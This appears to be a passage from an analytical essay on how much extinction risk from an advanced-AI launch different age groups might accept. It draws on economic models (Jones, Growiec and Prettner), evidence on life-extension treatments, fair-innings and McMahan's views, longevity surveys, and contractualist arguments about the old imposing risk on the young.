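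This result depends on the logarithm, under which more wealth always adds value, without limit. Economists often prefer a curve that levels off. A number usually written γ (gamma) describes the curve's shape. The logarithm is the case γ = 1, and higher values mean that extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ is above 1, even infinite wealth cannot raise the value of a year past a ceiling. The next table repeats the calculation with three curves, each set so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

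| Curve | 60 years left | 40 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 27% | 20% | 6% |
| γ = 2 | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 3% | 3% |

With the steeper curves, growth is worth only a small risk to anyone, and the differences between ages nearly vanish. The order can even flip back, so that older people would accept more risk than younger ones. If consumption became infinite overnight and γ were 2, the break-even risk would be 8% for someone with sixty years left and 13% for someone with ten. The younger person would have become fairly rich anyway with ordinary growth, so the sudden wealth adds less to her life.

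Income can matter as much as age. Jones points out that people who consume little would be more willing to gamble on growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the logarithmic case, someone who consumes a tenth of the American average has a break-even risk of 36% with sixty years left to live and 10% with ten years left. Young people in poor countries therefore have the most to gain from growth alone, if it reaches them.

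Old people may also care whether their grandchildren become rich. But the grandchildren would die in a failed launch too, so caring about them raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. If a woman with ten years left to live values the life of a grandson with sixty years left as much as her own, their combined break-even risk is about 24%, which is close to his figure and far above her own 6%.

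Extra years of life quickly restore the usual order, in which the break-even risk is higher for people with less time left. If success brought both 10% growth and 20 more years of life, the logarithmic formula would give a break-even risk of 51% for the person with sixty years left and 73% for the person with ten.

### Jones's planner

Jones doesn't divide people by age. In his first model, a planner who wants the greatest expected well-being decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so running the AI becomes less attractive. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk (10%/1%).

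With the logarithm, the value of a year has to rise from 6 to 10, so ln(c) has to reach 4. People then have to become about 55 times richer, which takes forty years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, the value of a year rises much faster as people get richer, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts under either curve.

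Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI makes people live longer. The extinction risk now comes all at once, when the planner adopts the technology, and the model gives the highest risk worth taking. The calculation includes people not yet born and discounts future well-being at 1% a year after allowing for births.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
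| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With the steeper curves, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk come "in the same units". Both affect how many years people live, so the falling value of extra consumption doesn't shrink the gain from a lower death rate. The later journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

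A lower death rate has such a large effect partly because Jones assumes that people die at a constant 1% a year whatever their age, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Halving the rate doubles that to 200. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so halving them adds only about eight years to a young person's life. AI would have to slow ageing to give the young another century. With our life table, γ = 2, 10% growth and no discounting, growth and halved death rates together give a break-even risk of 17% for someone with sixty years left and 36% for someone with ten.

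His planner also counts future generations. If the planner discounts the future much less, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if the death rate also halves, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and their longer lives now count for much more. Someone who cares only about people now alive can't use that increase as a reason to take the risk.

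Jones acknowledges that neither model includes the option of making AI safer before using it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified under most of the assumptions he tries, even if future generations count for nothing. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's income per head. If we apply his $250,000 per year of life to each age, avoiding the same risk is worth $150,000 to someone with sixty years left and $25,000 to someone with ten. The old have less to lose in this sense, but the sixfold gap disappears once both expect to live for centuries.

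### A much more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a similar method in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach far stricter limits. They suppose that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to 45%. One passage of the paper gives the first limit as 0.0028%, but the results table and closing discussion both give 0.28%.

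Jones's planner would accept a risk of several per cent even with a steeper curve, so the shape of the curve can't explain the difference. The two papers also use different values for being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. We infer from their results that they start from a multiple of about 47,000, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars. At that level, with γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. If we keep their other assumptions but use Jones's six, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Using the lower figure therefore requires defending the much higher value of life it assumes.

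Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction after a delay. On the same assumptions, their planner accepts it if extinction comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. Unless lifespans increase, nobody alive at the takeover would still be alive by then. A rule that counts only the interests of people alive at the takeover would therefore accept extinction after 120 years, which this planner rejects, so the model has no direct bearing on how to weigh today's old against today's young.

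### Will the treatments come in time?

All the break-even figures for longer lives assume that people benefit as soon as the launch succeeds. But someone first has to discover the treatments, test them on people, manufacture them and deliver them. Human trials of a new drug usually take six years or more, and most drugs that enter them fail.

AI might shorten the search for a drug much more than the testing. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about slowing AI, pointed out that scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine almost at once, and that trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time. The reader said these steps took years, but the first vaccines passed their trials within a year. Distribution was slower, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An old person's chance of benefiting from a launch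 may therefore depend on where she lives.

Treatments for ageing are especially slow to test, because it takes years to see whether people age more slowly. One planned American trial of the diabetes drug metformin would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age at once. A blood test that reliably predicted how long people would live could save time, but researchers would first have to show that changing the test result also changed lifespan.

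In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one of the best-known optimistic forecasts, Dario Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought this might include doubling the human lifespan to about 150, since life expectancy had already almost doubled during the twentieth century. If everyone now alive could reach 150, the break-even risk would be 54% for a 20-year-old with sixty ordinary years left and 87% for an 80-year-old with nine.

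The twentieth century may be a poor guide, though. Much of the increase came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, and those gains can't be repeated. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied ten places, including the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, from 1990 to 2019. They found that increases in life expectancy had slowed, and they expect that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100. Progress gets harder once most deaths happen in old age. In our life table, even halving every death rate then adds less than a decade to life expectancy.

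Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for treatments that markedly slow biological ageing, so their evidence doesn't directly contradict Amodei. It shows that treating one disease after another is unlikely to produce very long lives. Whether AI can slow ageing itself is a question about biology that trends in death rates from before such treatments existed can't settle.

Evidence from AI-designed drugs is encouraging but limited. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but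 the trial was small and short, and a larger one would have to confirm it. Also in 2025, another company, Recursion, abandoned a drug it had identified with AI for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

Work on ageing itself is at an earlier stage. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory cells, the new versions produced more than fifty times as much of some markers of that change. In January 2026, Life Biosciences said that American regulators had cleared a trial of a related method in patients with damaged optic nerves. If the method restores sight, that would be important evidence that doctors can reverse some effects of ageing in a living person, but making an 85-year-old's whole body young would still be a long way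 off. In careful tests, the drug rapamycin has lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth or somewhat more.

None of these results shows that AI can add even 20 years to human life, let alone centuries. But they come from systems far weaker than a superintelligence, so they can't show that a superintelligence would fail to do it.

### The stake of an 85-year-old

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous forum post, presents one of the few models that separate people by age. It combines American death rates with 2023 forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, and assumes that solving ageing will then take five years on average. For the author, who was born in 2001, the model gives a 10% chance of dying before such AI arrives, a 35% chance of dying because of it and a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved. For most people born after about 1970, the two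 most likely outcomes are death from AI and survival until ageing is solved. People born earlier are more likely to die before the AI arrives.

The model depends heavily on guesses. The author put the chance of solving ageing after a safe launch at 80% and admitted not having thought much about it. With later arrival dates and lower risk, the chance of dying from AI fell to between 1% and 4% for most people. One reader objected to the average of five years, because experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age. The author didn't think the results were a reason to speed up AI, and argued that even a selfish person would usually do better by working on safety and looking after their own health.

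The next table gives the chance, by age, that someone alive at a successful launch is still alive when the treatments reach her. We calculated it from our life table, assuming death rates stay as they are now until then.

| Age at launch | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 10 years | Alive after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |
| 40 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 60 | 94% | 85% | 59% |
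| 70 | 86% | 69% | 28% |
| 80 | 70% | 41% | 5% |
| 85 | 58% | 25% | 1% |

*Saying the quiet part out loud*, another forum post, describes choosing a launch date as negotiating a cut-off between those who get left behind and those who can live indefinitely. The table shows no sharp cut-off, since some 85-year-olds would survive a ten-year wait and some 60-year-olds wouldn't. Nobody could know in advance who would survive.

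With a ten-year lag, an 85-year-old has a one-in-four chance of receiving the treatments. If they would give her 1,400 more years, the lag cuts her expected remaining life after a safe launch from 1,400 years to about 360. Her break-even risk, compared with never launching, hardly changes. It is still about 98%, because 360 years is far more than the seven she can expect without advanced AI.

The lag matters far more if the treatments add only 20 years. The older woman's break-even risk is then 74% if they arrive at once and 42% if they take ten years, while a 20-year-old's stays at about 25%. Once the lag exceeds about thirteen years, the older woman's break-even risk is below the 20-year-old's, and the claim that the old should accept more risk is no longer true.

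A lag before the treatments arrive can also make an old person willing to accept more risk for speed. If the prize is 1,400 years of life and the treatments are immediate, an 85-year-old should be willing to accept an added extinction risk of up to about 9 percentage points to bring a safe launch forward by a year. With a ten-year lag, that rises to about 19 points, because the year she would save comes at the end of the wait, when she would be 95 and would face about a 20% chance of dying within the year. But a planner who adds up everyone's expected years would give her case less weight with the lag than without it, because she loses about 70 expected years from a year's delay instead of 120.

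Early and fairly ordinary medical progress would help her a great deal, even if it didn't stop ageing. If new treatments halved her death rate during the ten-year wait, her chance of surviving it would rise from 25% to 50%.

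## Whether seventy years is a full life if ageing can be treated

When every death counts equally, a year's delay must cut extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points to be justified. Counting only the years of life up to seventy lowers that threshold to 0.23 points. But the seventy-year limit comes from a world in which nobody can treat ageing, and a successful AI launch might change that.

### Fixed and moving norms

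A lifespan can be "normal" in at least three senses. It can be a fixed number of years, such as the traditional seventy, whatever medicine can do. It can be the span that most people in a society reach, which rises as people live longer. Or it can be the longest span that medicine could give someone. In a rich country today the three are roughly 70, 80 and 100 years, close enough that health planners rarely have to choose between them.

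After a successful launch, a fixed norm and one based on how long most people live could lead to very different conclusions. Under a fixed norm, an 85-year-old who died shortly before the launch would have missed nothing she had a claim to. Under the other, if most people went on to live 1,400 years, she would have had only 6% of a normal life. A child who dies today just before her fifth birthday has had about the same share of an 80-year life.

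If a fair innings is defined by how long people normally live, it would rise as lifespans rise, as Bostrom notes, but only after the AI is launched. A planner who sets the launch date today could say that people now have a claim to about 80 years, which leads to nearly the same policy as a fixed norm. If a fair innings is instead the longest lifespan within reach, someone has to decide whether a lifespan counts as within reach when the only known route to it might kill everyone.

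*The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) argues that life expectancy at birth is a poor norm for a fair innings because it doesn't give a sound basis for treating different generations equally. A biological limit to human life would be better, but many theories of ageing trace that limit to the ageing process itself. If medicine can slow that process, the only limit left is what medicine can achieve. The article concludes that the fair innings argument could then no longer justify denying people care because they had lived longer than normal. Nobody can slow human ageing like this yet, so the conclusion doesn't settle the launch date, but it does mean that a defender of the fixed norm needs a reason that doesn't come from biology.

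### Callahan's natural life span

Bostrom traces the appeal of seventy years as a full life to the illness and loneliness of old age. He argues that this appeal shows at most that we gain little from living much longer in present conditions. After a successful AI launch, an old person might be young and strong again, with friends and family who could also expect long lives. Bostrom doubts that her years would stop being valuable just because she had already lived seventy.

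Callahan, who wanted medicine to stop resisting death after a natural life span, defined that span in terms that don't depend on illness. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes his definition of it as one in which life's opportunities have "on the whole" been fulfilled. He was thinking of work, love, raising a family and life with other people. Later, in The Hastings Center's *When is a Good, or Tolerable, Time to Die?*, he asks when someone still in good health has lived long enough that neither she nor anyone else would judge her death an evil.

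Bostrom's explanation therefore misses Callahan's main claim. An 85-year-old may already have had a career, a marriage and children, and curing her arthritis would not give her a new kind of opportunity. The weakness in Callahan's claim is that the opportunities life offers depend partly on how long it lasts. Someone with two hundred healthy years could learn five professions or get to know her great-great-grandchildren. Callahan would presumably reply that this is more of the same. But more of the same is often worth having, and most people who have had friends still want friendship.

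### Boredom after three centuries

The philosopher Bernard Williams (not the health economist Alan Williams) wrote a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality. Pomona College's *Williams on immortality* summarises his two conclusions, that death is an evil but that living for ever would be worse. Both rest on a distinction between desires. Some desires leave a person equally content whether she fulfils them or loses them. Others, which Williams called categorical, are satisfied only if she achieves the aim. A wish to finish a book or see a daughter grow up can be categorical, and it gives her a reason to go on living.

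Williams's example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who takes an elixir that keeps her 42 for three hundred years. By then she has done everything a person of her character could want, and she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams argued that if her character stays the same, she eventually runs out of categorical desires, but if it changes enough to give her new ones, it isn't clear why she should care now about the life of the person she would become. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, explains the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that this argument applies to very long lives as well as endless ones. It would therefore cover a life of 1,400 years.

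John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that people can enjoy many pleasures, such as music and good food, repeatedly if they space them out. Other philosophers argue that boredom depends on temperament, so a life that became unbearable for one person might suit another indefinitely. Harris rejects any natural limit on lifespan. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes his view that saving a life is equivalent to delaying a death, so a duty to save lives is also a duty to extend them for as long as possible. He suggests that if the world became overcrowded, it might be better to limit births than lifespans. This is consistent with his fair innings argument, which limits people's claims to later years but not the value of those years.

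Even if Bernard Williams is right, his argument does little to support delay. Elina, in his example, tired of life at 342. If only years up to that age counted, a year's delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.67 points, which is much closer to 0.75 than to 0.23. His conclusion that death is an evil also supports the claims of the old, because an 80-year-old with a book to finish has a reason to live however long she has lived. And someone who grew bored after a successful launch could refuse further treatment, as Elina did.

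### A 75-year-old and a 15-year-old

Suppose a successful launch would let everyone still alive reach 1,400. If developers wait ten years and then succeed, a person who is now 75 dies at 85, just before the launch, and a person who is now 15 lives to 1,400. If developers launch now and fail, the two people die at 75 and 15. If developers launch now and succeed, both people live to 1,400.

The table shows how many years in total the two people fall short of each norm, assuming the normal span stays at 80 if the launch fails. The last column gives the highest extinction risk at which launching now does as well as a ten-year delay that is certain to end safely.

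| Norm | Delay, then success | Early failure | Early success | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventy years in every outcome | 0 | 55 | 0 | None |
| Whatever span is normal in that outcome | 1,315 | 70 | 0 | Any |
| 1,400 years in every outcome | 1,315 | 2,710 | 0 | 49% |

Under the fixed norm, the older person has already had her seventy years, so an early success adds no years that count. The child would lose 55 years in an early failure. The only reason to hurry would be the small chance that the child dies of something else during the wait.

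The result in the middle row is absurd. A delay that ends in success leaves the older person 1,315 years short of the new norm. Extinction leaves a total shortfall of 70 years, because everyone dies before the norm can rise. A planner who only wanted to reduce these shortfalls would rather kill both people than choose a delay under which both live longer. Wagland discusses a related version of fair innings, described by Oliver Leaman, in which the goal is to make everyone's lifespan as equal as possible. Leaman calls it an extreme form of egalitarianism. Philosophers call the general problem levelling down. If equality is all that matters, a change can count as an improvement even though it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

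A sensible comparative view must therefore use the same norm for every outcome. With today's norm of 80 years, it supports delay, as the fixed norm does. With a norm of 1,400 years, it allows a risk of up to 49% for the sake of the older person.

The choice between those norms depends on whom we compare her with. Most people born in the same year died at about her age or earlier, so she had a normal life by the standards of her generation. But her life was very short compared with that of the 15-year-old, who was alive at the same time. Few of us would say that someone who died of an infection in 1930 suffered an injustice because penicillin came into use in the 1940s. The complaint would make more sense if officials had held the drug back for ten years. The last people to die of old age during a deliberate delay could make the same complaint, since they would narrowly miss a treatment that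 nearly everyone younger received. A comparative view can therefore favour speed.

The whole-lifetime prioritarian sum avoids the problem because it doesn't need a norm. With the square root, it gives 46.6 for a delay that succeeds, 12.5 for an early failure and 74.8 for an early success. This ranks the outcomes in the order we would expect and justifies an early attempt at a risk of up to 45%. A much sharper curve, which subtracts 1/U for each person instead of adding √U, reduces that limit to 14% because it gives much more weight to the child's death at 15. These percentages are useful only for comparing the views, because half of the people in the example die during the delay, whereas less than a tenth of the people now alive would die in ten years at ordinary death rates.

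### McMahan's time-relative interests

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan measures the loss by how strong an interest a person has, when she dies, in the future she would otherwise have had. On whole-life views, the loss depends instead on her life from birth to death. McMahan calls this interest a time-relative interest. Its strength depends on how good that future would be and on how closely her present mind is connected to her later mind through memories, intentions and character. A newborn who dies loses more years than a 20-year-old, but she has almost no such connection to the adult she would become, so McMahan thinks her death is a smaller loss to her than the 20-year-old's is to him.

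The account has no set formula, but a simple one shows how it works. Suppose a person's connection to her future self starts at strength s and fades by a fraction k each year. Her interest in the next L years is then

s(1 − e^(−kL)) / k

If s is 1 for an adult and k is 2%, ten more years are worth about 9, sixty are worth 35 and 1,400 are worth 50. Centuries of extra life lose most of their weight because the person living them would have so little in common with the person alive now. Compared with never launching, the break-even risk is 30% for someone with sixty ordinary years left and 82% for someone with ten. Both figures were above 95% when every year counted equally.

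For adults, this account removes the fair innings claim altogether. A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old with a clear mind would each lose an interest worth 50 by missing a successful launch, because the formula doesn't include the years they have already lived. If the 75-year-old and the 15-year-old both start with full-strength connections, the highest risk worth taking is about 41%.

Infants count for less on this account, but that hardly affects the launch date. Children under five make up about 8% of the people who die in a year and about 8% of those an extinction would kill. If everyone who misses the launch loses the same amount, a year's delay still has to cut the risk by about 0.75 points even when we leave these children out entirely. A long delay would also give today's infants time to form strong interests, since they would be about ten years old if a launch killed them in ten years.

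McMahan's account has a harsher result for some of the very old. It implies that being cured is only weakly in the interest of a woman with advanced dementia, because she has only a weak connection to her own future. Bostrom imagines treating Alzheimer's disease by regrowing the lost neurons. If that also restored her memories and character, she might be strongly connected to the cured person. If it gave her a healthy brain without them, the account suggests she would gain little.

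A defender of delay could accept McMahan's account of how much each person loses and still say that people who have had less life should come first. That priority has to rest on fairness, because on his account a healthy old person can have as strong an interest in the future as a young one.

### Hospital patients over eighty

Bostrom argues that people in their eighties are best placed to judge what life at that age is worth. He relies on *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centres and asked each how much of a year in their present health they would give up for excellent health.

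On average, the patients judged a year in their present state to be as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. Fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up no more than one month of that year for excellent health. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time at all, while 6% would have chosen two weeks or less in excellent health over a year as they were. The patients' representatives, mostly spouses or adult children, often guessed wrong, and one in five underestimated the value the patient placed on their present life by the equivalent of three months or more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

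These answers count against the claim that years after seventy have little value. They also suggest that younger people overestimate how bad those years are, which fits Bostrom's explanation of why seventy seems enough. Tsevat thought patients had adapted to conditions they might once have considered unbearable.

However, the sample leaves out many of the people most likely to disagree. The researchers excluded patients in hospice or psychiatric care, and could include only people who were well enough to be interviewed and understood the question. Older Americans in a national survey were more willing to trade length of life for better health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found that they valued ten years in imperfect health as highly as 6.86 years in perfect health, or about eight months for each year. *Relationship between age and patients' current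 health state preferences* (Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues, 1999) found that, among 17,707 outpatients, older people placed a lower value on life in their current health, mostly because their health was worse.

Adults of all ages seem to have the opposite preference. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports that 64% of 1,000 American adults would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed them no physical or mental decline. Most of them were imagining frailty that Tsevat's patients had already experienced, and the question didn't specify how many years they would lose.

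Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) interviewed 121 Portuguese centenarians for *To Live or Die* and found that 31% wanted to live longer, 31% didn't and the rest took no clear position. Those who did not want to live longer often spoke of feeling useless, lonely or dependent on others, and some said that time passed slowly or that life had lost its meaning. Those who wanted to live longer tended to have better health, less pain and someone to confide in. This is roughly what Bostrom would predict, but we can't tell from these interviews whether those who found life meaningless would feel differently in a young body.

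### How long people want to live

Most people asked how long they want to live choose an age well above seventy, but not centuries above it. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), 76% of 8,750 American adults wanted to reach at least 80, and 29% wanted to reach 100. A Japanese survey cited in *How Long Would You Like to Live?* found an average desired age of 77, below Japanese life expectancy, and linked wanting a shorter life to fears about illness, money and isolation in old age. Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, surveyed five countries and found that the desired age rises with people's own age, income and health in all five except Japan.

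Many more people choose a longer life when good health is guaranteed. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, offered 1,000 Americans a choice between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When only the mind or only the body would stay young, about 65% chose 85. When both would stay young, 80% chose at least 120, and 42% of the whole sample wanted to live indefinitely. The respondents came from an online panel, and the paper argues for more spending on ageing research, but a second survey of 1,500 people also found that guaranteed health made longer lives more popular.

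People give more modest answers when they have to name a number themselves. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how long they would want to live. The median answer was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill that gave eternal youth. Only 29% of people offered the pill wanted to live for ever. But the answers weren't stable between this study and a larger one by the same team. The median with the pill rose from 150 to 500 years in Peru and fell from about 200 to 120 in China.

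If years counted up to the median age of 120, a year's delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.47 points to be worthwhile, which is twice the figure for a limit of seventy but well below 0.75. The surveys therefore suggest that seventy is too low a limit for the full cup view, at least if people stay healthy, but they don't show that most people want anything like 1,400 years.

These surveys can't show that anyone has a fair claim to the extra years. Someone may want to live to 500 and still agree with Harris that a child's first seventy years should take priority. The survey questions also concern a distant, unfamiliar life and don't mention any risk of extinction. Pew Research Center found in an earlier survey that 56% of Americans said they would refuse treatments that let them live dramatically longer, but 68% thought most other people would accept them. Some respondents must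 have been wrong about other people or about themselves.

In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom says it would be hard to discover people's true preferences and build them into a model of the best launch date. An advocate of speed might say that people who don't want very long lives are confused, and go ahead on their behalf. Haggstrom calls this paternalism, and he rejects it when pursuing radical life extension means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies. Taking people at their word greatly changes the risk they should accept. For someone who wants to live to 120 and no longer, the break-even risk is 40% at age 20, with sixty ordinary years left, and 78% at age 80, with nine left.

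## Whether the old may accept the risk for the young

A gamble that is good for the person who wants it can still be wrong to take if it risks other people's lives without their agreement. Suppose, for now, that the launch happens today or never, that success would give everyone 20 more healthy years, and that the extinction risk is 40%. A 78-year-old woman with ten years left can expect 18 years if the launch goes ahead (60% of 30), so she gains eight. An 18-year-old man with sixty years left can expect 48 (60% of 80), so he loses twelve. Someone with L years left can expect to gain 12 − 0.4L years, which is a gain for people with fewer than thirty years left and a loss for people with more.

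If the woman could take the gamble alone, few people would object, since doctors let patients choose dangerous operations. But she can't take it without risking his life too.

Nobody could compensate him afterwards either, because an extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as part of what justifies useful but risky activities. The woman could offer him money beforehand, but she couldn't pay enough to win his agreement and still come out ahead. Jones's estimates for Americans imply a value of $250,000 for a year of life, which makes her gain worth $2 million and his loss $3 million.

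### The two complaints

The young man can object that he would be risking sixty years of life to gain twenty, and that he wouldn't need the extra twenty until he was old. If the launch fails, he dies at 18 for a benefit that mattered most to people who had already had the adult life he would miss.

The woman can reply that without the launch she will almost certainly be dead in twenty years, while the younger man will probably be in good health. Her eight extra years would add 80% to the time she has left, while his twelve would add only 20% to his. She is asking for something he will want himself at her age, and if the world refuses, she won't get another chance.

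Adding up everyone's expected years of life doesn't help her, because Bostrom's average person has 40 years left and would lose four expected years, so a planner who wanted only the most years of life would refuse the launch too. But many philosophers reject adding up as a way to settle such a conflict, because it lets small benefits to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one.

### Prospects before the launch

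Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, is the view that an action is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. We compare people's complaints one at a time and act on the strongest. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, because no one else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

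The view is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be hurt. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposed that we measure each person's complaint by their prospects before the event. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about a thousand will die. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them at the time.

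If a launch brought 1,400 years of life, we could justify it to both the 18-year-old and the 78-year-old in the same way, because at a 40% risk each would expect 840 years, far more than they have now. If it brought only 20 extra years, we couldn't justify it to the 18-year-old that way. He would lose 12 expected years if we launched, while the 78-year-old would lose 8 if we refused. His complaint is larger, so Frick's test forbids the launch. The answer is the same if we include a newborn with 80 years left, who would lose 20 expected years, and a patient who would otherwise die this week, who would gain 12.

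The woman's best reply is that complaints should be measured as shares of the time each person has left. Her complaint is then four times as strong as his, and the test permits the launch. Contractualists haven't settled whether to measure a loss in years or in shares, so Frick's test leaves much of their disagreement unresolved.

### The lives people end up with

Scanlon originally judged complaints by how people's lives turn out. In the vaccine case, some child will almost certainly die under the riskier option, and that child's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg. So by this test, we should choose the safer vaccine.

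A launch, by contrast, has a 40% chance of killing everyone and a 60% chance of killing no one. If the complaint of someone who dies in a failed launch counts in full however unlikely the failure is, the young man's sixty years always outweigh the twenty she would miss. The test would then forbid a launch with a one-in-a-million risk and, by the same reasoning, most bridges and air travel. A more usable version multiplies each complaint by its probability. His becomes 40% of sixty years, or 24, and hers becomes 60% of twenty, or 12.

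*Fair Retirement Under Risky Lifetime* connects fair innings to a similar choice among egalitarians, between giving people equal chances and caring about what they actually achieve in their lives. The choice greatly affects age weights. The table uses Williams's weights with r set to zero, which makes a person's weight inversely proportional to their lifetime total, and sets the woman's weight at one. Before the launch, he can expect to live to 78 and she to 88, so his weight is only 1.13. If we look at outcomes, he lives only 18 years in total when the launch fails, and his weight is 4.9.

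| How we measure complaints | His complaint against the launch | Her complaint against refusing | Risk at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospects, in years | 12 | 8 | 36% |
| Prospects, as a share of years left | 20% | 80% | 54% |
| Prospects, with age weights | 13.5 | 8 | 35% |
| Outcomes times probability | 24 | 12 | 25% |
| Outcomes times probability, with age weights | 117 | 12 | 6% |

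Age weights hardly affect a comparison of prospects, because a healthy 18-year-old can expect a long life. They matter when we compare outcomes, so anyone who defends the young by appealing to fair innings also needs to defend comparing outcomes. Oddly, without age weights, the outcome test's limit of 25% is exactly the young man's own break-even risk, so the woman's interests don't affect it.

Other contractualists have looked for a position in between. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. That would strengthen both complaints, since a young person may spend years expecting a launch to kill him, and an old person may spend her last years watching a cure be postponed.

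*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, meaning chance in the world, and not for our own ignorance. This could make a large difference to AI, because a system that is ready to deploy may already be either safe or deadly, and the 40% may only express how little its developers understand it. In that case there is no objective risk to discount for, and if the system is deadly, the young man's complaint is for the full sixty years. But the developers have to decide whether to deploy the system before they know which it is.

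### Killing and failing to save

So far, a year lost in a failed launch has counted the same as a year missed because nobody launched. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. If that is right, the young man's complaint gets stronger, because a failed launch would kill him, while without a launch the woman would die of old age.

At a 40% risk, his complaint is already stronger than hers in expected years. The distinction matters more at 30%, where he loses four expected years and she gains eleven. His net loss of four years combines an expected loss of 18 years from being killed with an expected gain of 14. If we give about 40% more weight to the years he loses by being killed, his complaint matches hers. Her risk of being killed needs no extra weight, because she accepts it.

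LessWrong readers disagreed about this distinction when they argued about whether a pause harms the people who die waiting. The critic of acceleration pointed out that harm doesn't require force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without threatening him. Forcing a scientist to retire early wrongs her, but it doesn't wrong the patients her discoveries might have saved, because they had no right to her work. We also usually blame deaths from disease on the disease.

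The defender of acceleration replied that it didn't matter whether the dead could sue, because they would still be dead and policymakers ought to prevent that. The critic then conceded that people who die waiting are harmed, but denied that the regulators would be responsible. The critic argued that calling regulation harmful puts an unfair burden on its supporters, because we demand a stronger justification for hurting people than for failing to help them.

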